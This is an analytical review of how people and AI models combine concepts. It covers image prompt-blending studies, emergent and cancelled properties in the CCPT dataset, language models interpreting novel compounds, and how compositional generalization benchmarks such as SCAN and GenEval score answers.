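In the study, 100 people aged 19 to 25 saw the results for 22 pairs and ranked the four methods from 1 (best) to 4. The table gives the average ranks.

| Kind of pair | Averaging | Switching | Alternating | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, such as lion and cat | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
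| Different classes, such as turtle and broccoli | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Compound words, such as tea and pot | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| A portrait and a famous painting | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Two landmarks | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |

Switching and alternating did best overall, and neither reliably beat the other. Averaging did relatively well only for concepts of the same class, which Olearo and colleagues attribute to the visual features such concepts share. One exception was turtle and broccoli, for which averaging achieved a mean rank of 1.44, the best of any method on any pair.

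Olearo and colleagues conclude that the distance between concepts affects the outcome. Their rankings support this only in a limited sense, because they record which of four methods people preferred for each pair of concepts. The four ranks average 2.5 whether all the pictures are excellent or all are terrible, so the rankings cannot show whether distant concepts blend worse than close ones.

The study also reports that results can depend on the order of the two separate prompts, which is different from word order within a phrase. With the same starting noise, blending a peacock with an eagle gave different results from blending an eagle with a peacock. Switching and splitting tended to favour the first prompt, while alternating tended to favour the second. Order cannot matter in averaging, because both prompts get equal weight.

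This looks a little like the difference between a head and a modifier, but in switching, the first prompt dominates because it guides the steps that settle the overall shape. The evidence for order effects also consists mainly of example pictures, and it gives no reason to think that a model given the single prompt "pet fish" treats "fish" as the head.

For each method and pair in the survey, Olearo and colleagues generated pictures from ten seeds and picked the most appealing one, so these were not typical outputs either. The alternating method sometimes gave no visible blend and occasionally gave an excellent one. A tester who looks at only one picture per prompt could easily miss either result.

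### Three routes to a surprising picture

A picture can be surprising, first, because **the model fails to join the parts.** Averaging "car" with "lego bricks" gave a nearly ordinary car. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion v2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but failed with pandas, changing the background or lighting instead. They suspect the model had not seen pandas in different colours. That would fit the later finding by Sethi and colleagues that a shape seen in few colours is hard to draw in a new one.

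On the second route, **the model adds content from its training examples.** When Olearo and colleagues blended "A portrait of a man" with "Starry Night by van Gogh", three of the four methods made the man look like van Gogh. *Starry Night* is a landscape, so the likeness must have come from elsewhere, probably van Gogh's self-portraits. Using "bull" and "pit" as separate prompts gave something like a pitbull, although neither mentioned a dog.

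A single picture can involve both routes. The glass of iced coke is a failure to draw a tea cup, and the glass probably comes from training pictures.

The third possibility is that **the model joins the parts exactly as requested and the viewer supplies the new meaning.** One of Hampton's examples is a hand grenade that is also a toy. A model could draw an accurate grenade in an accurate toy box. The viewer might wonder whether the grenade is live, who put it there and which child will find it, none of which the picture shows. Harmless things can combine into a harmful image in the same way.

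Some evidence suggests that people add such meaning after recognising the parts. *Conceptual Combination During Sentence Comprehension* found that as people listened to sentences, properties of the noun became active before emergent properties of the whole phrase. This seems to conflict with Springer and Murphy's finding that readers confirm "peeled apples are white" faster than "peeled apples are round". But the findings could both be right, because the first study tracked comprehension as it happened and the second timed a judgement afterwards.

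### What carries over from people to models?

Research on people applies directly when the viewer supplies the meaning, because the viewer is a person. But most of the experiments used phrases rather than images. Someone who sees a man in a graduation gown planing a table may not think "Harvard-educated carpenter," and so never look for an explanation.

When the model fails to join the parts or adds content from training, the surprise originates in the model, and the human findings apply only by analogy. The analogy is close for van Gogh's self-portraits, which are familiar instances of portraits of a man by van Gogh, much as parrots are familiar instances of pet birds. It is looser for the pitbull, which is neither a pit nor a bull and is related to them only by name.

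There are good reasons to doubt that the analogy goes far. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, and nothing in that task requires it to learn that fruit rots or that skunks smell. Hampton traces some emergent properties to people solving such problems, and nothing would lead a model to draw the solution to a problem it cannot detect. Some psychologists think that people understand new phrases partly by imagining how things look and feel, which draws on experience that models lack. Models also make mistakes that people would not, such as giving trousers a third leg. Olearo and colleagues themselves say that their methods do not replicate the way people integrate concepts.

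However, the training data come largely from people. People decide what to photograph or paint and what to mention in a caption, so a model can learn human associations without having the experiences behind them. For example, it can learn that pictures captioned "pet bird" often contain a cage. Günther and Marelli's results support this for language, since statistics from text alone helped predict which unfamiliar phrases people would find meaningful.

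This argument is strongest for combinations that people have often described or pictured. For a new combination, the model has no descriptions of the whole to learn from, so it has to rely on the parts or on similar cases. Unfortunately, testers need the most help with these new combinations. Models are therefore more likely to share people's familiar examples and stereotypes than people's ways of resolving a conflict. This may be different for systems in which a language model plans the picture or rewrites the prompt, since language models can at least put such a conflict into words.

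### Four predictions

The research on people suggests four predictions about generative models. They are inferences, and none of the psychologists or AI researchers named so far proposed or tested them in this form.

1. Surprising outputs will concentrate in combinations of concepts that seldom overlap.
2. Where familiar instances of a combination exist, outputs will copy their properties.
3. Odd combinations of social groups will attract traits that explain the combination, and these will often be negative.
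4. One tester's list of possible surprises will miss some that other people would see.

Prediction 1 can hold for models that do not think like people, because when two concepts seldom overlap, any learner can infer little about the combination from facts about each. The main doubt is whether overlap is the right measure. Nothing is both a dog and a lead, but many photographs show the two together, so a model should have no trouble combining them. If how often two things appear together in training predicts unforeseen outputs better than category overlap does, the psychological findings would add little.

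The van Gogh portrait is the most suggestive case for prediction 2, but it should be treated with caution because Olearo and colleagues saw no similar effect with the other paintings they tried. Language models that plan pictures may have the same tendency. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* that useful plans can still rely on visual clichés, such as an hourglass for time pressure. A model that drew pet birds as varied as birds in general would count against prediction 2.

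Both predictions apply to pet birds, because the overlap is small but familiar instances are easy to find. The outputs hardest to foresee should therefore come from combinations with little overlap and no familiar instances.

Prediction 3 is the least secure for image models. People gave mostly negative emergent properties to socialist stockbrokers and similar pairs, but mostly positive ones to women in roles associated with men. The explanations people give may also be hard to draw. A written description of the carpenter can easily include "disillusioned with business", but a picture can only hint at it with a facial expression or an abandoned briefcase. An image model may also fail to combine the groups at all, as did the generator that had trouble putting Black African doctors and suffering white children in one picture.

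Prediction 4 is about the testers, who are people, so it doesn't depend on whether findings about people apply to models. People differ in the memories, rules and imagined scenes they use to make sense of a combination. Chen and colleagues point to a related problem, design fixation, in which designers stick too closely to a limited set of solutions. If testers do the same, one person's list could grow longer without becoming much more varied.

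The blending survey offers weaker support because it shows that people disagree about which blend is better, not that they notice different things in a picture. Even the clearest overall preference, for switching over averaging, held in only 61% of comparisons. Testers may also be looking at different pictures, since the same prompt can give a very different result with another seed.

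## Do language models combine concepts the way people do?

Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. They are easier to study than image generators because researchers can ask them the same questions they ask people, such as what is true of a peeled apple, what a "chocolate crocodile" might be, or whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. A picture of a pet bird, by contrast, does not show whether the image generator has stored the fact that pet birds talk. How language models combine concepts also matters for pictures when a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model draws.

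### Gained and lost properties

Song and colleagues compiled CCPT (Conceptual Combination with Property Type), a dataset of 12,315 examples of properties in combined concepts. Each example consists of a noun phrase, a property and a label. The dataset has 2,501 emergent properties, 1,613 cancelled ones and 8,201 inherited ones. An earlier benchmark of emergent properties had only 103 questions.

Song and colleagues searched books, news transcripts, Wikipedia and Reddit for comparisons that link a phrase to a property, such as a remark that the economy would be as unstable as an apple on a toothpick. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the properties that each comparison implied and picked out those that neither part of the phrase seemed to have. To find cancelled properties, the researchers started with properties of the head noun and looked for phrases to which they no longer applied.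 Crowd workers then chose the final labels.

Because of this selection, the share of emergent properties in CCPT (one in five) does not measure how often combinations gain properties. The labels are also rather noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.31 for candidate emergent properties and 0.41 for candidate cancelled ones.

The dataset supports three tasks. In property induction, a model is given a phrase and has to name an emergent or cancelled property, such as "unstable" for an apple on a toothpick. In noun phrase completion, it is given a head noun and an emergent property, such as "apple" and "rare", and has to supply a phrase that fits, such as "blue apple". In property type prediction, it is given a phrase and a property and has to choose the property's type.

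For the first two tasks, a judge rates how strongly the head, the modifier and the whole phrase each have the property. If these ratings are $R_H$, $R_M$ and $R_N$, each between 0 and 1, the emergence score $E$ and the cancellation score $C$ are:

$$E=\max\{R_N-\max(R_H,R_M),\,0\}\qquad C=\max\{\max(R_H,R_M)-R_N,\,0\}$$

Only the higher of the two ratings for the parts counts, so one part that already has the property is enough to spoil an emergent answer. Suppose the judge rates "unstable" at 0.1 for apples, 0.3 for toothpicks and 0.9 for an apple on a toothpick. The emergence score is 0.6. If "delicious" gets 0.9 for apples and 0.8 for the whole phrase, its emergence score is zero. (These ratings are invented.)

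The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for six models that answered without extra help, for a group of students, and for the answers already in the dataset.

| | Emergent property for a phrase | Cancelled property for a phrase | Phrase for an emergent property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
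| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Dataset answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

The students beat every model on both tasks with emergent properties, but three models beat the students on cancelled properties. The comparison favours the students, because Song and colleagues report the students' best result but average the models' scores over three runs. Only five students took part, and between one and three of them completed each test sheet. When the researchers kept the best of five answers from o1, its scores rose to 60.9 for emergent properties and 49.7 for phrases, well above the students' scores.

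GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested, which could have biased the scores. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings (.85) on 300 pairs of concepts and properties. When two people instead rated the answers to 30 items per task, the students still scored higher than GPT-4o, by 44.3 to 36.3 for emergent properties and by 39.0 to 20.4 for phrases. Their lead over that model therefore does not seem to come from the choice of judge.

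### Modifiers that give the answer away

The models differ most from the dataset when supplying a phrase. Their phrases had the requested property about as strongly as the students' did, with average ratings between 68 and 76 against the students' 72.5. But the models often picked a modifier that already had the property. The higher-rated part of the phrase averaged 36.4 for the property in the students' phrases, and between 43.8 (o1) and 57.0 (Llama) in the models'.

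For example, Song and colleagues consider "burned banknote" a poor answer when the banknote has to be useless, because "burned" suggests uselessness on its own. "Brown apple" is a good answer for "unappetizing", since neither brown things nor apples are generally unappetizing. The prompts stated the rule and included both examples, so the models did not fail for lack of instructions.

A likely reason is that language models learn which words tend to appear together, and the modifiers most closely associated with "useless" tend to mean something similar. A good answer needs a modifier that makes banknotes useless but not other things. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the students made the same mistake to a lesser degree. It is also hard to decide which modifiers make a thing useless, since someone could object that a burned candle has merely done its job, so "burned"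 does not imply "useless" after all.

Song and colleagues tried to improve the answers with a method based on spreading activation, a psychological theory in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to bring to mind. The program starts with the concepts in the task, such as "peeled" and "apple", and collects related ones from the model itself, ConceptNet or both. The model then discards those only weakly related to the starting concepts. The program repeats these steps up to five times, stopping early if the list hardly changes. The model then uses the list to answer.

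They tested the method on three models. Scores for cancelled properties improved most. The best version of the method raised GPT-4o's score from 55.5 to 63.3 and Qwen's from 52.7 to 64.7. Scores for emergent properties rose by two to five points. For phrases, GPT-4o gained about six points and Llama about five, but Qwen did not improve.

Llama's modifiers suggested the property much less than before (41.2 instead of 57.0), which was an improvement, but its phrases also had the property less strongly (64.2 instead of 74.7). The list of related concepts apparently steered the model away from obvious words without reliably leading it to a phrase that had the property. Although the theory behind the method describes human memory, better scores are not evidence that models combine concepts as people do, because the models may just benefit from considering more words before answering.

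In the third task, GPT-4o could usually tell whether a phrase had a property, such as whether peeled apples are white, but it was much less reliable at telling where the property came from, such as whether the whiteness is new. It was right about whether the phrase had the property 83% of the time, but chose the correct label only 56% of the time, while the majority vote of a group of crowd workers was correct 81% of the time. GPT-4o called 90% of the emergent properties emergent, but also 60% of the inherited ones. The test had equal numbers of emergent, inherited, cancelled and unrelated properties, and fewer than half of those that GPT-4o called emergent really were.

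### Explaining compounds nobody has heard of

Other researchers have studied what new compounds mean rather than what properties they have. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 explain 105 rare or new noun compounds. Crowd workers accepted 84% of its explanations, compared with 73% of those that other crowd workers had written.

This result does not show that GPT-3 understands compounds better than people do. The crowd workers earned a fixed sum for each explanation, so they had a reason to hurry and to submit something even without a good idea. Coil and Shwartz also noticed that the judges had rejected some reasonable explanations by people. The researchers had kept only compounds that they could interpret themselves, which implies that people with enough time can interpret all 105.

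GPT-3 did better on established compounds, where the judges accepted 96% of its explanations. Some of its errors on new ones were odd, such as explaining a chocolate crocodile as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which leaves out the chocolate. Coil and Shwartz report that Li, Carlson and Potts found a similar error, in which GPT-3 defined a banana table as a kind of banana. Li and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-3 followed the principles that make people's interpretations of new compounds predictable, and suspected that it relied on memorised knowledge about words.

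OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so Coil and Shwartz looked for memorised text by checking which short word sequences in the model's explanations also appeared in C4, a large collection of web pages. For established compounds, 97% of the matching sequences came from correct explanations, compared with 80% for new compounds. They conclude that copying is less useful for new compounds. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the overall rates of correct explanations were 96% for established compounds and 84% for new ones. Explanations that matched web text were therefore only slightly more likely than average to be right for established compounds, and slightly less likely for new ones.

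Ciapparelli and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with two other models, BERT-base and Llama-2-13b. They examined the lists of numbers the models use to represent words in context, rather than asking the models for explanations. They replaced a compound such as "snowman" with a paraphrase such as "man made of snow" and measured how much the numbers changed. A plausible paraphrase should change them less than an implausible one, such as "man for snow".

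The changes did follow people's ratings of the paraphrases, but much less closely for new compounds than for existing ones. Older models based on word vectors did better on new compounds. Ciapparelli adds in his doctoral thesis, *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, that the language models were clearly ahead on familiar compounds but fell behind on new ones. One possible reason is that some older models, such as the one Günther and Marelli used, have a separate step for combining words, which a language model lacks.

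In another experiment in the thesis, Ciapparelli used language vectors to predict which generated images people would choose as the best match for new compounds such as "cactus fish". The predictions mostly succeeded, but the vector for "fish" alone predicted choices better than a vector for the whole compound. People's choices therefore reflected visual information about the combination that the combined vector lacked.

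In *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) made new compounds from existing ones by replacing one word with a more general one. "Birthday cake" became "birthday dessert" or "event cake". They then asked small versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral to choose the right paraphrase of each compound from a list. Mistral did best, choosing correctly for 59% of existing compounds, 58% of new compounds that kept the second word (as in "event cake") and 47% of those that changed it (as in "birthday dessert").

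Rambelli and colleagues see serious limitations in these results, but some of the errors are debatable. In their example of a mistake, Mistral described a "glove container" as a container intended for gloves. The answer key required "a container that contains gloves", because that was the relation in "glove box". Many people would accept either. People often disagree about such relations, and the study had no human comparison group, so its scores do not show that people would have done better.

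### Is a homemade cat a cat?

Phrases with an adjective seem to cause fewer problems. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked models whether the thing such a phrase describes still belongs to the category that the noun names. A counterfeit dollar is not a dollar, but a counterfeit watch is usually still a watch. To judge this, a reader has to know which properties a thing needs to count as money or a watch, and which of them the adjective removes.

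The researchers compared models with people on 798 phrases, such as "fake crowd", using a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these phrases, 180 did not occur in C4, so the models had probably never seen them. Most models did as well on these phrases as on common ones. The larger models also did better than a simple program that guessed from the nearest familiar phrases, so they were probably not just reusing the answer for a similar phrase, such as "fake watch" for "fake handbag".

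In a smaller test, a short story gave the context needed to decide, for example, whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. It is if it consists of paid actors, but not if it consists of painted dummies. Three large models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral) chose the intended answer about as often as people did.

Without a story, people often disagree, and the models reproduced this disagreement less well. Recent models gave a typical answer (one within a standard deviation of the human average) for up to 95% of the phrases. This standard is easy to meet, since only one model did better than a rule that always answered "definitely yes" for adjectives like "useful" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake". Ross and colleagues therefore compared the full spread of human ratings with the probabilities a model assigned to each answer, using a measure that is 0 when the two match and 1 when they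 do not overlap. With a cut-off of 0.25, Llama 3 70B was reasonably close to people on 75% of the phrases.

When asked whether a homemade cat is still a cat, people gave ratings spread fairly evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", whereas most models strongly favoured "definitely yes". The models may have followed the usual pattern for "homemade", since a homemade cake is a cake and a homemade table is a table. Most models also answered "definitely yes" when asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, while most people answered "probably yes". In general, Llama 3 matched people less well when people disagreed more. Ross and colleagues point out that it is debatable whether a model's probabilities should match the split of opinion in a group of people.

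The researchers also had Llama 3 write 12 short stories about each phrase and then answer the question for each story. Its homemade cats were now knitted or made of cardboard, and its ratings came closer to the human ones. For "fake crowd", it wrote about costumed actors queuing for a video game and about mannequins at a Christmas market. Across all the phrases, however, the answers from the stories matched people's less often than the probabilities did (61% against 75%).

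### Why do the results conflict?

The four studies of new phrases measured different things in different models.

| | Models | What the researchers measured | Results on new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil and Shwartz | GPT-3 | Written explanations | Worse than on established ones, but better than crowd workers |
| Ciapparelli and colleagues | BERT-base and Llama-2-13b | Changes in internal numbers | Much worse than on existing ones, and worse than older models |
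| Rambelli and colleagues | Small versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral | Choice from a list | Lower for the best model, especially with a new head |
| Ross and colleagues | Models of up to 72 billion parameters | Ratings of category membership | Mostly as good as on common ones |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, models did worse on new compounds than on existing ones. The conclusions differ mainly because Coil and Shwartz compared GPT-3 with people in a hurry, while Ciapparelli and colleagues compared their models with older models that had a built-in way to combine words. GPT-3 was also much larger than BERT-base or Llama-2-13b, and size often helps. In Ross and colleagues' study, for example, larger models usually chose the intended answer more often.

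The tasks also differ in how many answers they allow, since a written explanation can use any sensible relation but a choice from a list has only one right answer. Ross and colleagues asked only about category membership, and an adjective such as "fake" indicates category membership more clearly than the first noun of a compound indicates its relation to the second. A model could therefore handle "fake handbag" well and still fail to interpret "pome orchard".

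A model's internal numbers and its answers can also give conflicting evidence about how well it combines concepts. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined both in the same models, using questions that included whether "the alleged thief was arrested" implies that the thief was arrested, whether a small elephant is a small animal, and whether a turncoat is a kind of coat. A simple program could use the internal numbers to predict the right answers to the first two kinds of question better than chance, and the numbers also helped to distinguish trenchcoats from turncoats. But the models' answers were erratic. Further training to follow instructions cut one Llama 2 model's score on the first kind of question from 78 to 18 out of 100, although the evidence from its internal numbers stayed fairly stable.

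Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but do not consistently use this information. They acknowledge that finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. The models' answers may also need careful interpretation. Three models have the same score on the first task (78.49), and five of the 12 results on the elephant task are exactly 33.33, which would happen if each of those models gave the same answer to every question. If so, the fall from 78 to 18 may partly reflect a change in the answer a model gives most often, not a loss of ability.

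The newest model in any of these studies is a December 2024 version of o1, and even Dhar and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Models have become much more capable since then, so a score of 20 or 30 on CCPT doesn't show what a model of late 2026 can do. Within CCPT, o1 did clearly better than the other five models at cancelled properties and at supplying phrases, but not at naming emergent properties. These differences between tasks may persist in newer models even if the scores change, because naming a new property places other demands on a model than explaining a phrase does.

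### Familiar instances and longer lists

Prediction 2 was that outputs would copy the properties of familiar instances. The gap between existing and new compounds fits this, since a model trained on many descriptions of snowmen does not need to work out what one is. But the gap shows only that familiarity helps. A direct test would check whether a model also gives familiar properties to members that lack them, for example by making every pet bird in its stories talk. CCPT cannot provide this test because Song and colleagues deliberately removed well-known phrases from it.

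The errors suggest that the prediction may be too narrow, because familiar examples can't explain them. When GPT-3 placed chocolate crocodiles in African rivers, it fell back on what it knew about the head noun, "crocodile". The models that treated a homemade cat as a real cat seem to have followed the usual effect of the modifier, "homemade". When a combination has no familiar instances, testers could therefore look for properties that one part normally brings but the combination should cancel.

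Prediction 4 was that one tester's list of possible surprises would miss some that other people would see. A language model could easily add to the list, but there is reason to doubt that one answer from one model would be enough. The best of five answers in CCPT was often much better than a typical one, so a single request can miss something that the same model would produce on another try. Ross and colleagues found that Llama 3 matched people least well where people disagreed, which is where a second opinion would be most useful.

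Asking a model repeatedly may still miss things a group of people would notice. Llama 3 wrote about knitted and cardboard cats when it had to imagine specific scenes, but its stories matched the range of human judgments for fewer phrases overall. None of these studies had people or models list possible surprises and then counted what each list missed, so they support prediction 4 only indirectly.

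## Would compositional generalization benchmarks reveal an unforeseen output?

CCPT is unusual in giving a model credit for naming a property that neither part of a phrase has. Most tests of how models combine familiar parts belong to the older tradition of compositional generalization benchmarks. These test a model on thousands of new combinations, so they might reveal surprising outputs, but that depends on how the designers decide which answers are correct.

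### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of these benchmarks. SCAN pairs each of 20,910 commands in simplified English with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Run" becomes RUN, "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.

In one test, neural networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, while "run", "walk" and "look" also appeared in longer commands such as "run twice". The networks then had to translate "jump twice". The training examples contain enough information to work out the rule:

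$$\text{translate}(x\ \text{twice})=\text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

Since "jump" becomes JUMP, "jump twice" must become JUMP JUMP. Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". But the best network Lake and Baroni tested translated only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands correctly. When they instead divided all the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network scored 99.8%, so the networks could handle many new combinations.

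The networks also did well (90.3% for the best one) when "turn left" was the command they had seen only by itself. Its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left". Seeing the action in those answers was apparently enough for the networks, whereas a person would need only the rule.

Later benchmarks share this design. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) write the correct answer for a combination of parts $c_1,\dots,c_K$ as:

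$$f(c_1,\dots,c_K)=g\big(\phi_1(c_1),\dots,\phi_K(c_K)\big)$$

Each function $\phi_k$ turns one part into a piece of the answer, and $g$ combines the pieces. In "jump twice", "jump" becomes JUMP, "twice" becomes an instruction to repeat, and $g$ carries out that instruction. The designers choose test items whose parts and rules all appeared in training but whose combinations did not.

### From SCAN to 2026

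SCAN covers very little English grammar, so *COGS* (2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. A model has to translate each sentence into a logical description of who did what. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that early Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the new ones. In CFQ, another benchmark from that period, a model has to turn questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. Its designers kept the parts about equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible.

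Part of the difficulty came from the training data. The Transformers handled familiar words in new positions fairly well, but not familiar structures in new positions, such as "the pizza in the oven" as a subject when such phrases had appeared only as objects in training. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo point out in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) that the COGS training set has many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase. When they added more ways, the models did better. Sethi and colleagues found that variety in training helped image models in a similar way.

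Specialised methods now score almost perfectly on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, although *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they rely on extra training data or on designs that may not work elsewhere. In 2023, Lake and Baroni got good results from a standard Transformer by training it on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented language, until it could infer a new language's rules from a few examples.

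Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) re-examined this approach in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. Their copy of the Transformer scored 95.2% on the original test, but only one of the 200 test languages contained a kind of rule that was missing from training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for inputs of two symbols to 64.5% for inputs of eight, a length included in its training. The network could apply each of two rules correctly and still fail when one rule had to follow the other. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar structures and has not learned to apply rules in general.

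In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model imitates the correct answers piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, it tries several answers and receives a reward only when a whole answer exactly matches the key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024.

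| Test | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer action sequences than in training | 11.9 | 18.5 |
| SCAN, "turn left" in new commands | 69.0 | 71.5 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| CFQ, average of three versions | 81.1 | 83.1 |

The gains are modest. When Fu and Liu let the models make many attempts at each item, the two methods did about equally well, which suggests that reinforcement learning mainly helped the models choose answers they could already produce.

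It is hard to know which combinations are new to a model trained on much of the web. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing a model every combination and asking it to write a program that reproduces the answers. In their task, a string of four letters determines which squares of a four-by-four grid contain a star, and each letter controls four squares. A concise program needs one entry for each letter, while a poor one just lists all 16 grids. Xu and colleagues scored programs from 0 to 100 for how well they captured the rule. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, but 0.7 when each controlled four random squares. Its programs for the random squares still got nearly every grid right because they were little more than lists, so checking only the answers would have missed the failure.

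All the models in that study date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may find the rule more easily. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe language models as still unreliable at solving new problems composed of familiar ones, even though they can solve some tasks that no human can. To address this, they trained a model inside a harness, the software around a model that controls what text it receives and lets it use tools or call other models. Their harness divides a long task into short pieces. After training on short tasks, the combined system handled tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the same model without the harness improved less. The combined system also transferred what it had learned from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

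The harness works because each call to the model handles a familiar kind of piece, even when the whole task is new. This works well for very long documents, but emergent properties can seldom be split up this way. If one call processed "pet" and another processed "skunk", neither output would be likely to include the smell a pet skunk might leave in the living room.

### Do the requested things appear?

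Image benchmarks use the same idea. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) makes its prompts by filling templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]" with random words from fixed lists. One program finds the objects in the picture, and others check their number, position and colour. A picture is correct if it contains everything in the prompt, as specified. The best model of 2023 produced a correct picture 61% of the time.

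GenEval has since become too easy. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the pictures and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% right. GenEval's automatic check gave it only 82.1%, because the programs it uses judge pictures from newer models less accurately. *EPIC* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.5 judged as correct 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong.

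Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote 800 harder prompts, such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". They count five elements here (three, pink, pigs, jumping over, sheep), and other prompts have up to ten. A vision model answers one question about each element. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to the right answer for element $i$, the score for a picture with $N$ elements is:

$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

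Suppose the vision model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of four elements and 0.1 to the fifth because the pigs are standing still. The score is 0.61, although a strict judge would call the picture wrong. A benchmark score of 81 therefore does not mean 81% of the pictures are correct.

On this measure, the best model that Kamath and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 44.6 without prompt rewriting. *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 had scored 81.0 by November 2026. The table gives recent scores on four benchmarks, which are not comparable because they use different scoring methods.

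| Benchmark | What a picture has to get right | Recent scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | One or two objects and their colour, number or position | 96.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, judged by people) |
| GenEval 2 | Three to ten elements | 81.0 (GPT-Image-2), 59.7 (Nano Banana Pro) |
| T2I-CoReBench, composition part | Many objects, properties and relations, and written text | 94.9 (GPT-Image-2), 93.8 (Nano Banana Pro) |
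| GenOlympiad | Strict constraints, such as 23 dice that add up to 131 | 23.9 (Nano Banana Pro), 14.9 (GPT-Image-2.5) |

The last row comes from Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), who filled *GenOlympiad* with 801 prompts that they expected current models to fail. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5, higher than any image model, though its pictures were less attractive. Help from a language model also raised scores substantially in other cases. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts. Bai and colleagues raised the GenEval 2 score of Qwen-Image-2.1, an open image model, from 15.0 to 79.5 by putting it inside a system that plans the picture, checks it and tries again.

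Leading systems can usually put the requested objects, colours and relations into one picture, but they still often fail when a request requires exact counting or calculation.

### What the answer key leaves out

Anyone who turns left twice ends up facing backwards. This is an emergent property, since neither "turn left" nor "twice" implies it, but SCAN's answer for "turn left twice" is only LTURN LTURN. Under exact matching, a language model would get no credit if it added "you are now facing backwards" to this answer, and full marks if it gave the answer alone, whether or not it could have worked out the new direction. This is a sensible way to measure translation, but a perfect score doesn't show what else the model associates with the combination.

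The image checks usually ignore additions instead of penalising them. GenEval's templates and word lists allow the prompt "a photo of a brown apple". People know that brown apples tend to be shrivelled, although the prompt does not mention it. To score the picture, one program looks for an apple and greys out the background, and another picks the colour that fits best. A smooth, shiny brown apple passes, and so does a shrivelled one on a compost heap surrounded by wasps, because the procedure does not score the shrivelling, the heap or the wasps. If the apple is so shrivelled that the first program fails to recognise it, the picture is marked wrong for having no apple.

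GenEval 2 has the same gap. Its formula contains one probability for each requested element, so giving the pigs wings would not lower the score as long as the vision model still recognised the pigs.

Some newer benchmarks score things that the prompt doesn't state. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the prompt describes three stones in a puddle and a scarf on a fence post, then asks for the scene before everything melted. The correct picture contains a snowman, which the prompt never names. GPT-Image-2 drew the snowman but added a fourth stone and left a second scarf on the fence, and they count both as errors. Other checks can easily miss such additions. Another system's checklist checked for a red scarf on the post, so a picture with one scarf on the snowman and another on the fence passed.

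An answer key can therefore include a property that is missing from the words. But the snowman is in this key because whoever wrote the request started with a snowman and described its remains. A benchmark can test only for emergent properties that its designers already know about, so a model's unexpected addition will count as an error or go unnoticed.

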